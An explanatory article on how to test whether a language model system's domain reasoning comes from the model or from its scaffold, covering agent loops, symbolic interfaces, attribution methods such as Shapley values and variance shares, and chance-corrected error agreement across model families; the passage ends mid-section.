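# Does the Scaffold or the Model Do the Reasoning? How to Test Where a Language Model System's Domain Competence Comes From

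## Models, scaffolds and representations

A language model system is software that runs a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue any text it receives. Companies and research groups use such systems for specialist work, such as identifying an unknown compound from its spectra, answering medical examination questions or repairing faulty code. The model rarely does this work alone. People have written instructions for it, chosen a notation for the problem, connected it to databases and calculators, and placed it all in a program that calls the model repeatedly. When such a system reasons much as a chemist or an engineer would, it is not obvious which part produces the reasoning.

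Models from different companies sometimes reason alike about a specialist problem when given the same symbolic description of it and the same permitted moves. This may be because the models learned the same methods from the same textbooks, although some observers conclude that the description, or the software that supplies it, is doing the reasoning. Few studies examine shared symbolic descriptions directly. The most detailed accounts of how models, scaffolds and representations fit together come from research on coding agents and agents for laboratory science.

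### The model on its own

The model, in the strict sense, is the trained network. Software turns the input text into tokens, which are integers that stand for words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. The software samples one, adds it to the end and runs the model again. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 300 papers, describes reasoning as this same next-token prediction, repeated. A model that works "step by step" writes intermediate steps as text and then continues from them. It is doubtful that the written steps reflect the computation that produced the answer, as the survey also notes.

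Using a model in this way does not change its weights, the numbers set during training, so the input text must contain everything specific to the problem. One model can therefore behave very differently under different prompts. Anand and colleagues go further and call reasoning "a family of scaffolded behaviors", adding that reported gains may come from prompts, retrieval or checking programs rather than better general reasoning. Their claim is about a body of research and does not establish how much each of these contributes in any given case.

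Models from one developer that share a lineage of data and training, such as GPT, Claude, Qwen or Llama, form a model family.

### One turn of the agent loop

The scaffold is everything that people or programs wrote around the model: prompts, tools, memory and the loop that runs them. Many engineers call it the "harness". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) is a first-hand account of the scaffold of OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI.

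Suppose a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The scaffold assembles a prompt from standing instructions, definitions of the available tools (one runs shell commands, another updates a written plan), a note on which folders the agent may change, the current directory and, last, the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final message or a tool request. Here the model returns a request to run the command that prints the README. Nothing has happened to the user's computer yet, because the model has only produced text in an agreed format. The scaffold runs the command, appends the tool request and the file's contents to the prompt, and sends the longer text back to the model. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model returns a message for the user with no further tool request.

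Codex resends the full history with every call because its requests are stateless, meaning that nothing carries over on the server from one call to the next. When the history grows too long for the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens in one call, the scaffold replaces it with a shorter substitute. The scaffold therefore partly determines what information from earlier in a long job is available to the model.

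Bolin also says that Codex comes with instructions written for particular models and uses them unless the user supplies others. Anyone who compares models by swapping them in Codex and keeping the defaults therefore changes the instructions too.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, divides the scaffold into six parts. They turn raw signals into readable observations, select what enters the prompt, run the loop, translate replies into executable actions, store files and progress, and check or block what the model proposes. A symbolic interface combines several of these jobs. It presents a domain to the model as defined symbols and accepts only defined moves in reply. For example, a chess program might print the position in standard notation and refuse an illegal move.

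A configuration is a particular model running in a particular scaffold with particular settings. A trace is the record of a run, including the model's written steps, its tool calls and their results.

### The configuration as a two-part policy

In the theory of sequential decisions, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. *Aviary* (Narayanan, Ponnapati and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to language agents, which receive observations and produce actions as text. It represents each agent as a graph of deterministic and random steps. A model on its own is a single random step. An agent that first looks up documents has a deterministic step followed by a random one. Another design samples several answers and uses a deterministic rule to choose among them, which can raise the score without changing the model.

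Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, build on this framework and split the policy in two:

π_overall(a | s) = f( π_LLM(a | s), π_scaffold(a | s) )

Here s is the situation at a given step (the task prompt and the history so far), and a is the next action, which can be a tool call, a piece of reasoning or a final answer. The model component, π_LLM, governs which tokens the model produces. The scaffold component, π_scaffold, covers the prompting strategy, tool-call routing, memory management and the order of operations. The function f combines the two components.

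The equation does not specify f, and there is no reason to expect it to be a simple sum. In Codex, the model and the scaffold alternate, each working on the other's latest output, so a single successful run does not divide into separate contributions from each. An experimenter can instead replace one component, hold the other fixed and see what changes.

The boundary of the scaffold is also a matter of convention. Ríos-García and colleagues count tools as part of the environment, so every configuration in their study has the same tools. Guo and colleagues include the interface a model uses to reach its tools in the scaffold. The wider definition suits questions about credit, because people chose and built the tools. However, a scaffold effect measured under the narrower definition leaves out whatever the tools contributed.

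### Notation, information and tools

People who say that "the representation" made a system competent may mean any of three things. The representation proper is the notation in which the problem is written, such as prose, code, a graph or an equation. Information is what the text adds to the problem, such as a definition, a hint or a worked example. Tools compute part of the answer outside the model.

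A small logic circuit is enough to distinguish them. Inputs A and B feed an AND gate. An OR gate combines the result with C to give output X, and an exclusive-OR gate combines the same result with B to give output Y. All three inputs start at 1. If A changes to 0, how many outputs change?

The answer is one. Before the change, X is 1 and Y is 0. Afterwards the AND gate gives 0, but C alone keeps X at 1. Y changes to 1 because an exclusive-OR gate gives 1 when its inputs differ.

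| Version | What the model receives | What the model must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | The description above | Recover the wiring from the sentences, then trace both cases |
| Boolean equations | G = A ∧ B, X = G ∨ C, Y = G ⊕ B, with A = B = C = 1 | Trace both cases |
| Equations and a hint | The same equations, and the remark that an OR gate with one input at 1 always gives 1 | Trace Y, and apply the remark to X |
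| Equations and a simulator | The same equations, and a tool that takes values for A, B and C and returns X and Y | Choose two calls and compare the results |

Moving from prose to equations changes the notation but not the problem. The hint supplies the one step that a careless solver would miss, and would do so equally well in prose. With the simulator, the model no longer has to evaluate any gates, but it still has to know what to ask for. A tool that also counted the changed outputs would leave the model almost nothing to do. These choices are independent, so two notations, with or without the hint and with or without the simulator, make eight versions of one problem.

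*Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier for LLM Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on circuits in fifteen notations and formally distinguishes changing the notation from adding information. The system encodes the question with L, runs the model π, and decodes the answer with L⁻¹, which is written L⁻¹πL. L must be an isomorphism, so the encoding loses nothing and can be reversed. A hint is a separate operation, g, which changes the question before it is encoded and gives L⁻¹πLg. The formalism does not cover tools.

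In practice, converting a problem to another format can easily do part of the solving. One of the fifteen formats, a step-by-step signal trace, prints a gate as "OR(101)" followed by its result. This supplies intermediate results that the other notations leave to the solver. The trace also omits the wire names, so nobody can use it to work out what happens when an input flips. Even the Boolean version that Yang and colleagues print leaves out the four of the circuit's sixteen gates that feed neither output, so a little of the tracing was already done in the conversion.

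A symbolic interface usually changes all three things together. Its symbols are a notation, its list of permitted moves gives information about which operations matter in the field, and the interface does some of the checking that a practitioner would otherwise do by rejecting illegal moves. Changing only one of them takes deliberate design. Ríos-García and colleagues, for example, varied only the information. They kept the tools and tasks the same and wrote the tool descriptions at three levels of detail, from a brief statement to a full one with examples and error conditions.

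### A short history of scaffolds

The familiar agent loop dates to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which prompted Google's PaLM-540B with a few human-written examples of alternating thoughts, actions and observations. An action reaches the outside world and returns an observation, whereas a thought changes only the text from which the model continues. For factual questions, the model could only search for a Wikipedia page, look up a string on it, or finish with an answer. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later disputed the explanation for ReAct's gains in planning tasks, attributing them to the close similarity between the examples in the prompt and the test problems. On that account, the information in the examples helped the model, and interleaving thought and action added little.

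*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) then redesigned the interface while holding the model fixed. It supplemented the Linux shell with a small set of commands for searching, viewing and editing files, and added a syntax checker that discards invalid edits. With this "agent-computer interface", GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% of SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bug-fixing tasks from real Python projects, compared with 11.0% using the plain shell. The paper also highlights a larger gain of 10.7 points, but the shell agent in that comparison (7.3%) had no worked demonstration in its prompt and SWE-agent did, so the figure combines the effects of the interface and the demonstration. Since then, as Guo and colleagues recount, developers have begun to train models to plan, use tools and recover from errors, so the models themselves can now do some of what once required a scaffold.

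### Domain-appropriate reasoning

Reasoning is domain-appropriate when it uses the concepts, constraints and checks that a competent practitioner of the field would use, whether or not the answer is right. What counts depends on the field. Ríos-García and colleagues observe that identifying ions in a solution benefits from cycles of hypothesis and test. Planning a chemical synthesis backwards from its target benefits from searching a tree of possible routes, and molecular simulation benefits from a loop of simulating, validating and refining. The definition excludes valid solutions reached by a route that no practitioner would take, so somebody has to write down the expected concepts and checks for each field before looking at any traces.

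A correct answer is weak evidence of such reasoning. In the circuit above, a solver who believes that A affects only X, and who overlooks C, also answers "one". Models also give correct answers with faulty reasoning on real examinations. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) tested open models on the Spanish examination for medical residents and checked their reasons for rejecting the wrong options. Qwen3-8B rejected at least one option for a wrong reason in 38% of its correct answers (interval 27% to 51%), and the larger Gemma-3-27B did so in 13% (7% to 24%). These estimates are rough, and the judge that graded the reasons made some mistakes.

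A model's reasoning can also improve while its accuracy stays the same. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models could spot falsified definitions. GPT-5.2 caught 96.1% of them with its reasoning mode on and 96.2% with it off, but its explanations were almost always correct only when the mode was on.

Sound reasoning can also be marked wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a physics question on metal fatigue whose reference answer assumes a maximum of 10⁷ load cycles. A maximum of 10⁶ is equally standard, but a model that uses it is marked wrong even if its physics is sound. Such cases are common enough to distort whole benchmarks. Physicists audited several leading benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) and found that frontier models were nearly perfect on well-defined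 textbook-style problems. They attributed the apparent shortfall to flawed questions and grading.

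## Stating the claim so that it can fail

An attribution claim holds that a stated part of a configuration is responsible for a stated result. The claim that a symbolic interface does the reasoning usually rests on an argument from similar behaviour:

1. Models from several families received the same interface.
2. With it, they reasoned alike about the problem, and reasoned well.
3. The families differ, so whatever they had in common must explain the likeness.
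4. They had the interface in common.
5. Therefore the interface, and not the model, is responsible for the reasoning.

*Numbers Beat Words* (Shu, Chen and Li, 2026) makes roughly this argument about industrial control. Because four open models all tuned a tank controller well with identical scaffolding, it attributes the benefit to the scaffolding.

The conclusion does not follow, because the interface is not the only thing the models have in common. They also share much of their training material, and in these experiments they face the same tasks and the same scoring. Nor do the premises support the words "and not the model", since every run also had a capable model in common.

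*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) makes a related point mathematically, for the narrower case of operators who adjust a model's next-token probabilities while it runs. Suppose that in some context the model gives token w probability P(w), but users see it with probability Q(w). As long as Q uses no token that P rules out, the operator can turn P into Q by adding log Q(w) − log P(w) to the model's raw score for each token. A different model, trained to produce Q directly, needs no adjustment. Both systems produce the same output probabilities, so an observer can't tell which one is running, however much output they see. Someone who can replace a part and run the system again has a better chance of telling, but the argument from similar behaviour includes no such comparison.

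### An invented example with three families

Suppose that model families A, B and C score 80, 82 and 81 out of 100 with a symbolic interface. These scores are invented, and so are the three sets of scores that the same models might get without the interface.

| | A | B | C | Average gain from the interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the interface | 80 | 82 | 81 | |
| Without it, if it raises all three | 30 | 32 | 31 | 50 |
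| Without it, if it does nothing | 80 | 81 | 79 | 1 |
| Without it, if it evens them out | 30 | 55 | 78 | about 27 |

The top row alone is not enough to tell which of the other rows is true. If the interface raises all three families equally, it matters a great deal but does not explain why they are alike, because they were just as alike without it. The interface makes them alike only if it reduces the differences between them, and in that case it does almost nothing for C.

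Suppose that a fixed rule, with no model, also scores 81 when it chooses moves through the interface. This is compatible with every row. The models' score of 81 would then be no evidence of domain-appropriate reasoning, since something that does not reason gets the same score. This would not show that the models follow the rule or that they reason badly.

Such rules exist for real tasks. *MetroLLM-Bench* (2026) tests models as the software behind a public transport kiosk, and includes a script that calls the route planner and the fare calculator in a fixed order and submits the result. The script scores 77.1 overall, above Mistral Nemo 12B (56.67) but below every other model in the ranking. It scores 93.5 on routing, where forwarding the planner's output is nearly enough, but only 52.1 on questions that depend on the time of travel. A total score can therefore make the model look unnecessary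 for all the tasks when it is unnecessary only for some.

### Rival explanations

At least five explanations could produce scores of 80, 82 and 81, and more than one may hold at once.

The scaffold may contain the answer, or a procedure that leads to it. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a strong model examined a set of tasks about what other people believe and then wrote a scaffold for a weaker model. The best such scaffold raised the weaker model's score by 0.423, to 0.912. The strong model had worked out the structure of the tasks and written it down, leaving the weaker model only the cases that no explicit procedure covered. Several weak models given that scaffold could well perform similarly, and the reasoning they displayed would be partly the strong model's. A human expert who writes an interface can unknowingly do the same. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of command-line agents,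 lists such injected procedural knowledge among the sources of gains that can be mistaken for better reasoning by the model.

Alternatively, the interface may bring out a competence that the models share but do not show when prompted in the ordinary way. *Structured but Silent* (2026) looked for hidden information of this kind in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models. Simple classifiers reading the models' internal activations identified which capabilities a request requires with 92.5% to 94.8% accuracy. When the models were asked to state the requirements after four worked examples, their accuracy was 54% to 69%. The gap is large in all four families, but it overstates how much information the models hold without reporting it, because classifiers given only the text of the request already reached 83% to 86%. A model also may not use the information that a classifier can read from its activations.

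The models may be alike because they learned from the same textbooks, or because one learned from another's outputs, which is called distillation. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) describes an airline booking task in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2, from different companies, explained a failed search in almost the same words and then formatted their final replies with bold headings and lists. Neither the user nor the system prompt had asked for that format, and GPT-5 answered the same request more compactly. A single case does not establish distillation, but it does show two models sharing a format that the scaffold did not specify.

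The task or the measure may be too coarse to separate the models. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) examined τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents that checks whether the database ends in the correct state. When the right response is to refuse a refund, the correct state is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes. That agent scores 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks. Scores can also bunch at the top of the scale. If 80 of the 100 tasks in the invented example are easy and most of the others are faulty, any competent model will score near 80, with or without the interface.

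Finally, the effect may depend on the pairing of model and scaffold. The interface may happen to suit the three families tested, so their agreement is weak evidence about a fourth. In *Proof of Time* (2026), which tests judgments about scientific papers, one structured prompt tended to help Claude models, left GPT models about the same or slightly worse, and had mixed effects on Gemini models. *BaziQA-Benchmark* (2026) is closer to a symbolic interface. Its questions come from competitions in Bazi, a Chinese system of divination with a symbolic notation, and its reasoning protocol orders the steps without adding knowledge of the field. With identical symbols as input, the protocol did not produce uniform gains. Singh's *Scaffolding the Strategist* found that the better condition on an economics problem differed between GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini.

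### What "accounts for" can mean

Even with these rivals out of the way, the sentence "the scaffold accounts for the result" can make four different claims.

It may mean that the scaffold is necessary, so that the configuration fails without the scaffold. This claim needs a pass mark and a list of models. With a pass mark of 70, an interface that evens out the three families is necessary for A and B but not for C. *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models* (2026) reports that one small model scored 0.317 when it answered directly and 0.933 when it translated the problem into constraints for a symbolic solver. Taking several direct answers and choosing the most common one did not help (0.283). Among the methods tried with that model, the solver was necessary for a high score, although the symbolic layer did not win in all nine local-model conditions.

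A stronger claim is that the scaffold is sufficient without a capable model. To test it, an experimenter has to replace the capable model with a rule, a random choice or a much weaker model. In the solver study, the solver alone solved every problem in a set of 120, so the remaining difficulty for a model on that set was translating the problems faithfully. *Legal Is Not Good* (2026) gives a contrary case, in which a format closely resembling a symbolic interface prevented invalid moves but didn't make small language models play well. The models played a new strategy game, either in free text or through a typed format for moves. The typed version of each model beat the free-text version, winning 41 of 50 games in one case and 38 in the other, because 98% of the free-text agents' moves were invalid. Yet a simple rule beat all four agents 50–0. A player that chose its moves at random also beat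 all four, though the 50–0 score doesn't cover those games.

"Accounts for" may also mean that changing the scaffold has a larger average effect than changing the model. The answer then depends on which scaffolds and models are compared. Guo and colleagues collected software repair results that show both effects. In one scaffold, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the later Opus 4 raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%. GPT-4o's scores ranged from 23.2% in one scaffold to 38.8% in another. The model looks more important here, but comparing two similar models would have reversed that. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) measures the scaffold's effect as the difference between a model's best and worst scores across three scaffolds. Adding a fourth scaffold could widen that difference but not narrow it.

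The remaining claim is that the scaffold explains more of the variance in scores than the model does. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that this is often so for long tasks and models of comparable strength. Their thesis is testable because they state that an experiment under these conditions would refute it if the models, on average, produced more variance than the scaffolds. For their own experiment, they chose three models with similar scores on a coding leaderboard. This fits the limits of their thesis, but it means the result provides little evidence about models of unequal strength. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues make a similar claim about performance for a given price.

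A variance share describes a particular collection of scores. If every configuration in a study has the interface, the interface explains none of the variance, even if removing it would lower each model's score by 50 points. Lewontin (2006, first published in 1974) made this point about genes and environments in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*. The share of variance attributed to genes depends on which environments are in the sample, and vice versa, so neither share is a fixed property of the cause.

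### Why no percentage is unique

When the model and the interface are both necessary, there is no single correct way to divide the score between them. Suppose a model scores 0 without its interface, the interface scores 0 without the model, and together they score 80. Removing either one loses all 80 points, so by that measure each accounts for 100% of the score.

Lewontin gives the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, an observer can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. If one mixes mortar and the other lays bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks does not measure their contributions. Epidemiologists face the same difficulty. According to *Educational note*, an account of types of causes, Rothman proposed in 1976 that a disease arises from sets of component causes that are sufficient only in combination. A case that needs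 both smoking and alcohol would not occur if either were removed, so it counts towards both. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* gives published figures for the share of oesophageal cancer deaths attributed to each of five exposures, which add up to 115.8%: 39.1% for smoking, 31.8% for alcohol, 19.0% for a diet low in fruit, 18.6% for high body mass and 7.3% for chewing tobacco.

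Some rules do force the shares to add up. The best known is the Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, which averages a part's contribution over every order in which the parts could join. With v for the score, S for the scaffold and M for the model, the scaffold's share is

φ(S) = ½ [v(S) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(S and M) − v(M)]

*Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) uses the Shapley value to divide credit among an agent's modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. As *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states, the Shapley value is the only rule with four properties: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable parts get equal shares, a part that never changes the result gets nothing, and shares from separate games can be added. Someone who doesn't require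 all four could divide the credit differently. In the example with two necessary parts, the Shapley value gives each part 40 points, regardless of how long the interface took to write.

The shares also depend on what replaces the model when it is removed, because something must still choose the moves. In the case where the interface raises a model's score from 31 to 81, the replacement could be a random player that scores 10 with the interface and 0 without it. The scaffold's share is then ½(10) + ½(50) = 30 points, or 37% of the total. If the replacement is instead a fixed rule that scores 81 with the interface and 0 without it, the same formula gives the scaffold ½(81) + ½(50) = 65.5 points, or 81%. *Agents that Matter* (2026) measures how such design choices change the credit each agent in a group receives.

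Zhang and colleagues point out that anyone comparing models has to isolate what the model contributes, though they accept that separating model from scaffold is artificial in deployed systems, where users only meet the two together. Their argument is sound as long as the comparison measures what happens when one part changes. For example, "Without the interface this model drops from 81 to 31" is a definite claim that doesn't require dividing the 81 points between model and scaffold.

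### A claim that an experiment could refute

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) proposes that an evaluation of a component should state what support the component changes, which outcome it affects and what resources it uses. An attribution claim must also specify what replaces the component. *Beyond Direct Gains*, by He, Dai and colleagues, shows why, using hints for 2,000 undergraduate mathematics problems. A hint may help because of its content, or merely because the prompt now contains a block formatted like a hint. They therefore compared five conditions: no hint, the format alone, a helpful hint, a misleading hint and a hint containing a false fact. Helpful hints beat the format alone by an average of only 1.22 points.

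The claim also needs to name the component precisely. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) holds the model and the test items fixed, but it cannot separate the effect of a scaffold's architecture from the effect of the prompts inside it. A study with that design can only support a claim about the scaffold as a whole.

For the three invented families, a claim that could fail might be: "On these 100 tasks, replacing the interface with prose that contains the same information, while keeping the tools and token budget the same, lowers every family's score by at least 20 points, and a fixed rule using the interface scores at least 20 points below every family." The claim fails if C scores 78 with the prose, or if the rule scores 81. Each rival explanation needs its own test. These tests include an ablation, which removes or neutralises one component, and a crossed design, which runs every model in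 every scaffold on the same tasks.

| Rival explanation | Test that would expose it | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The scaffold contains the answer | Put a fixed rule, a random player or a much weaker model in the interface; in an ablation, replace worked examples with neutral ones | The stand-in scores about as well as the capable models, or their scores fall once the examples are neutral |
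| The interface releases a competence that the models share | Test the relevant knowledge separately, without the interface; then add a model that lacks it | The original models have the knowledge, and the added model gains little from the interface |
| The models are alike through training | Compare their answers and errors without the interface; add a model with a different training history | The original models make the same unusual choices without the interface, and the added model does not |
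| The task or measure is too coarse | Run an agent that does nothing; add harder tasks and compare results task by task | The idle agent scores well, or the models separate on the harder tasks |
| The effect depends on the pairing | Run a crossed design that includes families outside the original group | The gain from the interface changes in size or direction from model to model |

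## Giving different model families the same interface

To test whether an interface makes models reason alike, an experimenter can give it to several model families and measure how similar their reasoning becomes. Few studies do this with a symbolic interface, and the two that come closest are small, so most of the evidence comes from mathematics problems, general question answering and coding agents.

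### Setting up the comparison

The experimenter first fixes the interface so that only the model changes between runs. *TSBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand chemical reaction mechanisms, runs every model in the same version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, with the same roles, prompts, tools, workflow code and rules for keeping the history. To reshape a molecule, the model calls a tool that changes one bond length, bond angle or dihedral angle (the twist around a bond) at a time. The interface also gives every model a list of the bonds that form and break in the reaction, which a chemist would otherwise have to work out.

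The model families should differ in both developer and strength. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Anthropic's Haiku and Opus, at opposite ends of the company's range, both did better with a multi-agent scaffold, but two frontier models from other providers did not. Testing only Anthropic's models would have made the benefit look general. Different brand names also don't guarantee different models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no public link between the two models.

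Each family then needs repeated runs with and without the interface, because models sample their outputs and a single run can mislead. The experimenter should also count how often each model uses the interface, so that a difference in following instructions isn't mistaken for a difference in reasoning. *Can LLMs Reason Structurally?* (2025) told models to answer problems about data structures by writing a Python function. Gemini models often returned a final answer instead, but did about as well as the others when they wrote the code.

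Accuracy alone does not show whether the models reason alike, so the experimenter also compares their errors and strategies. Two models that reach the same answer may have chosen different operations, or the same ones in a different order. A symbolic interface makes strategies easier to compare because it records every operation in the same vocabulary.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose that two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They therefore agree, in the sense of both succeeding or both failing, on 68% by chance. An observed agreement of 90% is less impressive than it looks. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a correction that Geirhos and colleagues published in 2020 under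 the name "error consistency". It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp) = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69

Here c_obs is the observed agreement and c_exp is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always succeed and fail together. In the example, both models are right on 75 questions and both are wrong on 15, whereas chance would produce only 4 shared failures.

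The correction is essential when an interface raises accuracy, because higher accuracy can raise raw agreement even if the models are no more alike. Two models with independent errors agree on 50% of questions if each is 50% accurate, and on 82% if each is 90% accurate.

Error consistency counts two wrong answers as agreement even when the answers differ. Goel and colleagues therefore developed Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), which compares the answers themselves. For each multiple-choice question, CAPA multiplies the probabilities that the two models assign to each option and adds up the products. The average of these sums over all questions is the observed agreement. CAPA calculates chance agreement by assuming that each model spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options, then adjusts the observed agreement for chance with the same formula as error consistency.

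If each question has four options and we treat each model's chosen answer as certain, the chance level in the example is 0.64 + 0.04/3 ≈ 0.653. If the models pick the same wrong option in all 15 shared failures, CAPA is about 0.71. If they pick the same wrong option in only 5 of the 15, as expected from random guessing among the three wrong options, CAPA is about 0.42.

Models share many errors even without a special interface. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. The more accurate the models, the more similar their mistakes. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 349 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, against 12.7% by chance. Among 71 models on another, they did so 60% of the time, against 33%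 by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company.

The pattern also appears in at least one specialist field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right.

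Strong models that make the same mistakes through a symbolic interface may therefore have made them without it. An evaluator can attribute the similarity to the interface only after showing that chance-corrected agreement is higher with it than without it. The main studies of shared scaffolds report each model's scores instead of agreement between models, so their evidence of convergence is mostly about accuracy.

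### Workflows and reasoning tools

In *Why Search When You Can Transfer?*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) moved whole workflows from one model to others. A workflow here is a program that controls when to call the model, run code or take a vote among several answers. Their system, SWIFT, has GPT-4o-mini write a workflow for a new task after reading examples from other tasks. For mathematics, the workflow typically samples several solutions and verifies them. For programming, it runs tests and retries. Du and colleagues then ran the workflows with three other models on six benchmarks.

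| Model | Average with a plain prompt | Average with the workflows | Largest gain | Smallest gain, or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-fast | 68.61 | 79.84 | +22.85 (HotpotQA, questions that combine several documents) | +1.70 (GSM8K, school arithmetic) |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.42 | 79.36 | +33.52 (DROP, reading comprehension) | +3.05 (HumanEval, programming) |
| Gemma-3-12B-IT | 73.45 | 73.52 | +4.40 (MBPP, programming) | −9.88 (MATH, competition mathematics) |

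Scores rose in 16 of the 18 pairs of model and benchmark, but the gap between the best and worst averages widened from 4.8 to 6.3 points. Gemma had the best average of the three models with a plain prompt and the worst with the workflows. These results do not support Du and colleagues' description of the workflows as "universal cognitive scaffolding". The averages also made Grok and Qwen look much more alike than they were. With the workflows, their averages were within half a point of each other, but Qwen led by 12 points on DROP and Grok by nearly 13 on MBPP.

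Gemma's score on MATH fell from 58.23 to 48.35 with that workflow, which chains several solution attempts, a vote and a step that extracts the final answer. Du and colleagues suggest that Gemma does not follow instructions precisely enough, so errors accumulate from step to step, but they did not test this explanation. Workflows that sample several answers also use more computation than a plain prompt, which may account for some of the gains.

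*Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools* (Ebouky, Bartezzaghi and Rigotti, 2025) gives models four reasoning tools, each a separate call to the same model with its own prompt. One analyses the question, another recalls similar solved problems, a third checks the current answer and the last looks for an earlier step to return to. The model chooses when to call them. With these tools, GPT-4.1 rose from 26.7% to 43.3% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, which is about five more problems solved. The new score is close to the 44.6% of o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained specifically to reason.

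For four other models, Ebouky and colleagues averaged scores over AIME 2024 and two further sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Plain prompt | With cognitive tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.7 | 45.1 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 48.0 | 58.9 | 10.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 23.1 | 29.2 | 6.1 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 34.4 | 51.8 | 17.4 |

All four models improved, but the gap between the best and the worst grew from 24.9 to 29.7 points. The larger model in each family gained more, so the gap between the two Qwen models grew from 5.3 to 13.8 points and the gap between the two Llama models grew from 11.3 to 22.6. Qwen's lead over Llama shrank, however, from 13.6 to 7.1 points for the larger models and from 19.6 to 15.9 for the smaller ones. These opposite effects are a good reason to vary both model family and model size when testing a scaffold.

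The most useful single tool also differed by model. On another set of mathematics problems, backtracking helped Qwen2.5-7B most, recalling related problems helped Qwen2.5-32B most, and analysing the question helped both Llama models most. Two things weaken any claim about the tools themselves: the models with tools could also write code, which was not mentioned in the plain prompt, and Ebouky and colleagues acknowledge that they tailored the prompts to the models they tested.

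A smaller comparison also found unequal gains. *Humains-Junior* (2025) applied one standard prompt to four models on a 100-question test of factual accuracy. GPT-4o gained 11.8 points, Gemini 2.5 Pro 5.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.6, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 0.3. Gemini was already the most accurate of the four, and the gap between the best and worst models grew from 14.8 to 19.3 points.

### Symbols for robots

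*Can LLMs Translate Human Instructions* (Ma, Nguyen and Xu, 2025) comes closer to a shared symbolic interface. A learning algorithm controls a simulated four-legged robot and, as it learns, divides the robot's surroundings into numbered regions, which serve as the symbols. GPT o3-mini, Claude 3.7, DeepSeek-r1 and Grok each received the regions as a graph, with an instruction such as "go east to the end, turn north until past the wall", and had to return the regions the robot should cross, for example 5 → 11 → 2 → 3 → 4. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures overlap with an expert's sequence, including its order.

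On the coarsest map of a maze, all four models scored 1. On the finest, Grok scored 0.89, o3-mini 0.87, DeepSeek 0.65 and Claude 0.34. Ma and colleagues write that every model stayed above 0.5, but Claude's score in their own table is below that. In a second environment, where the robot has to push a block into a pit and cross over it, all four models again scored 1 on the coarsest map. On the finest, DeepSeek and Grok scored 1, o3-mini 0.86 and Claude 0.77.

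The four families agreed perfectly on the coarsest maps, but a map with few regions allows few plausible routes, so their agreement is weak evidence of a shared way of reasoning. They diverged on finer maps, though this result is also uncertain because each score averages four runs of a single instruction. Ma and colleagues used only o3-mini for their larger experiments with more instructions, so they did not test whether the differences between families would persist.

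*Neuro-Symbolic Control with Large Language Models for Language-Guided Spatial Tasks* (Ali, Saglain and colleagues, 2025) gives the model a much smaller job. The model reads an instruction such as "Move the red object to the right of the blue object" and picks one of four labels: right of, left of, above or below. A small neural network, the controller, then moves the red object. Ali and colleagues compared Mistral-7B, Phi-2 and LLaMA-3.2 using the same controller, with 20 episodes per task.

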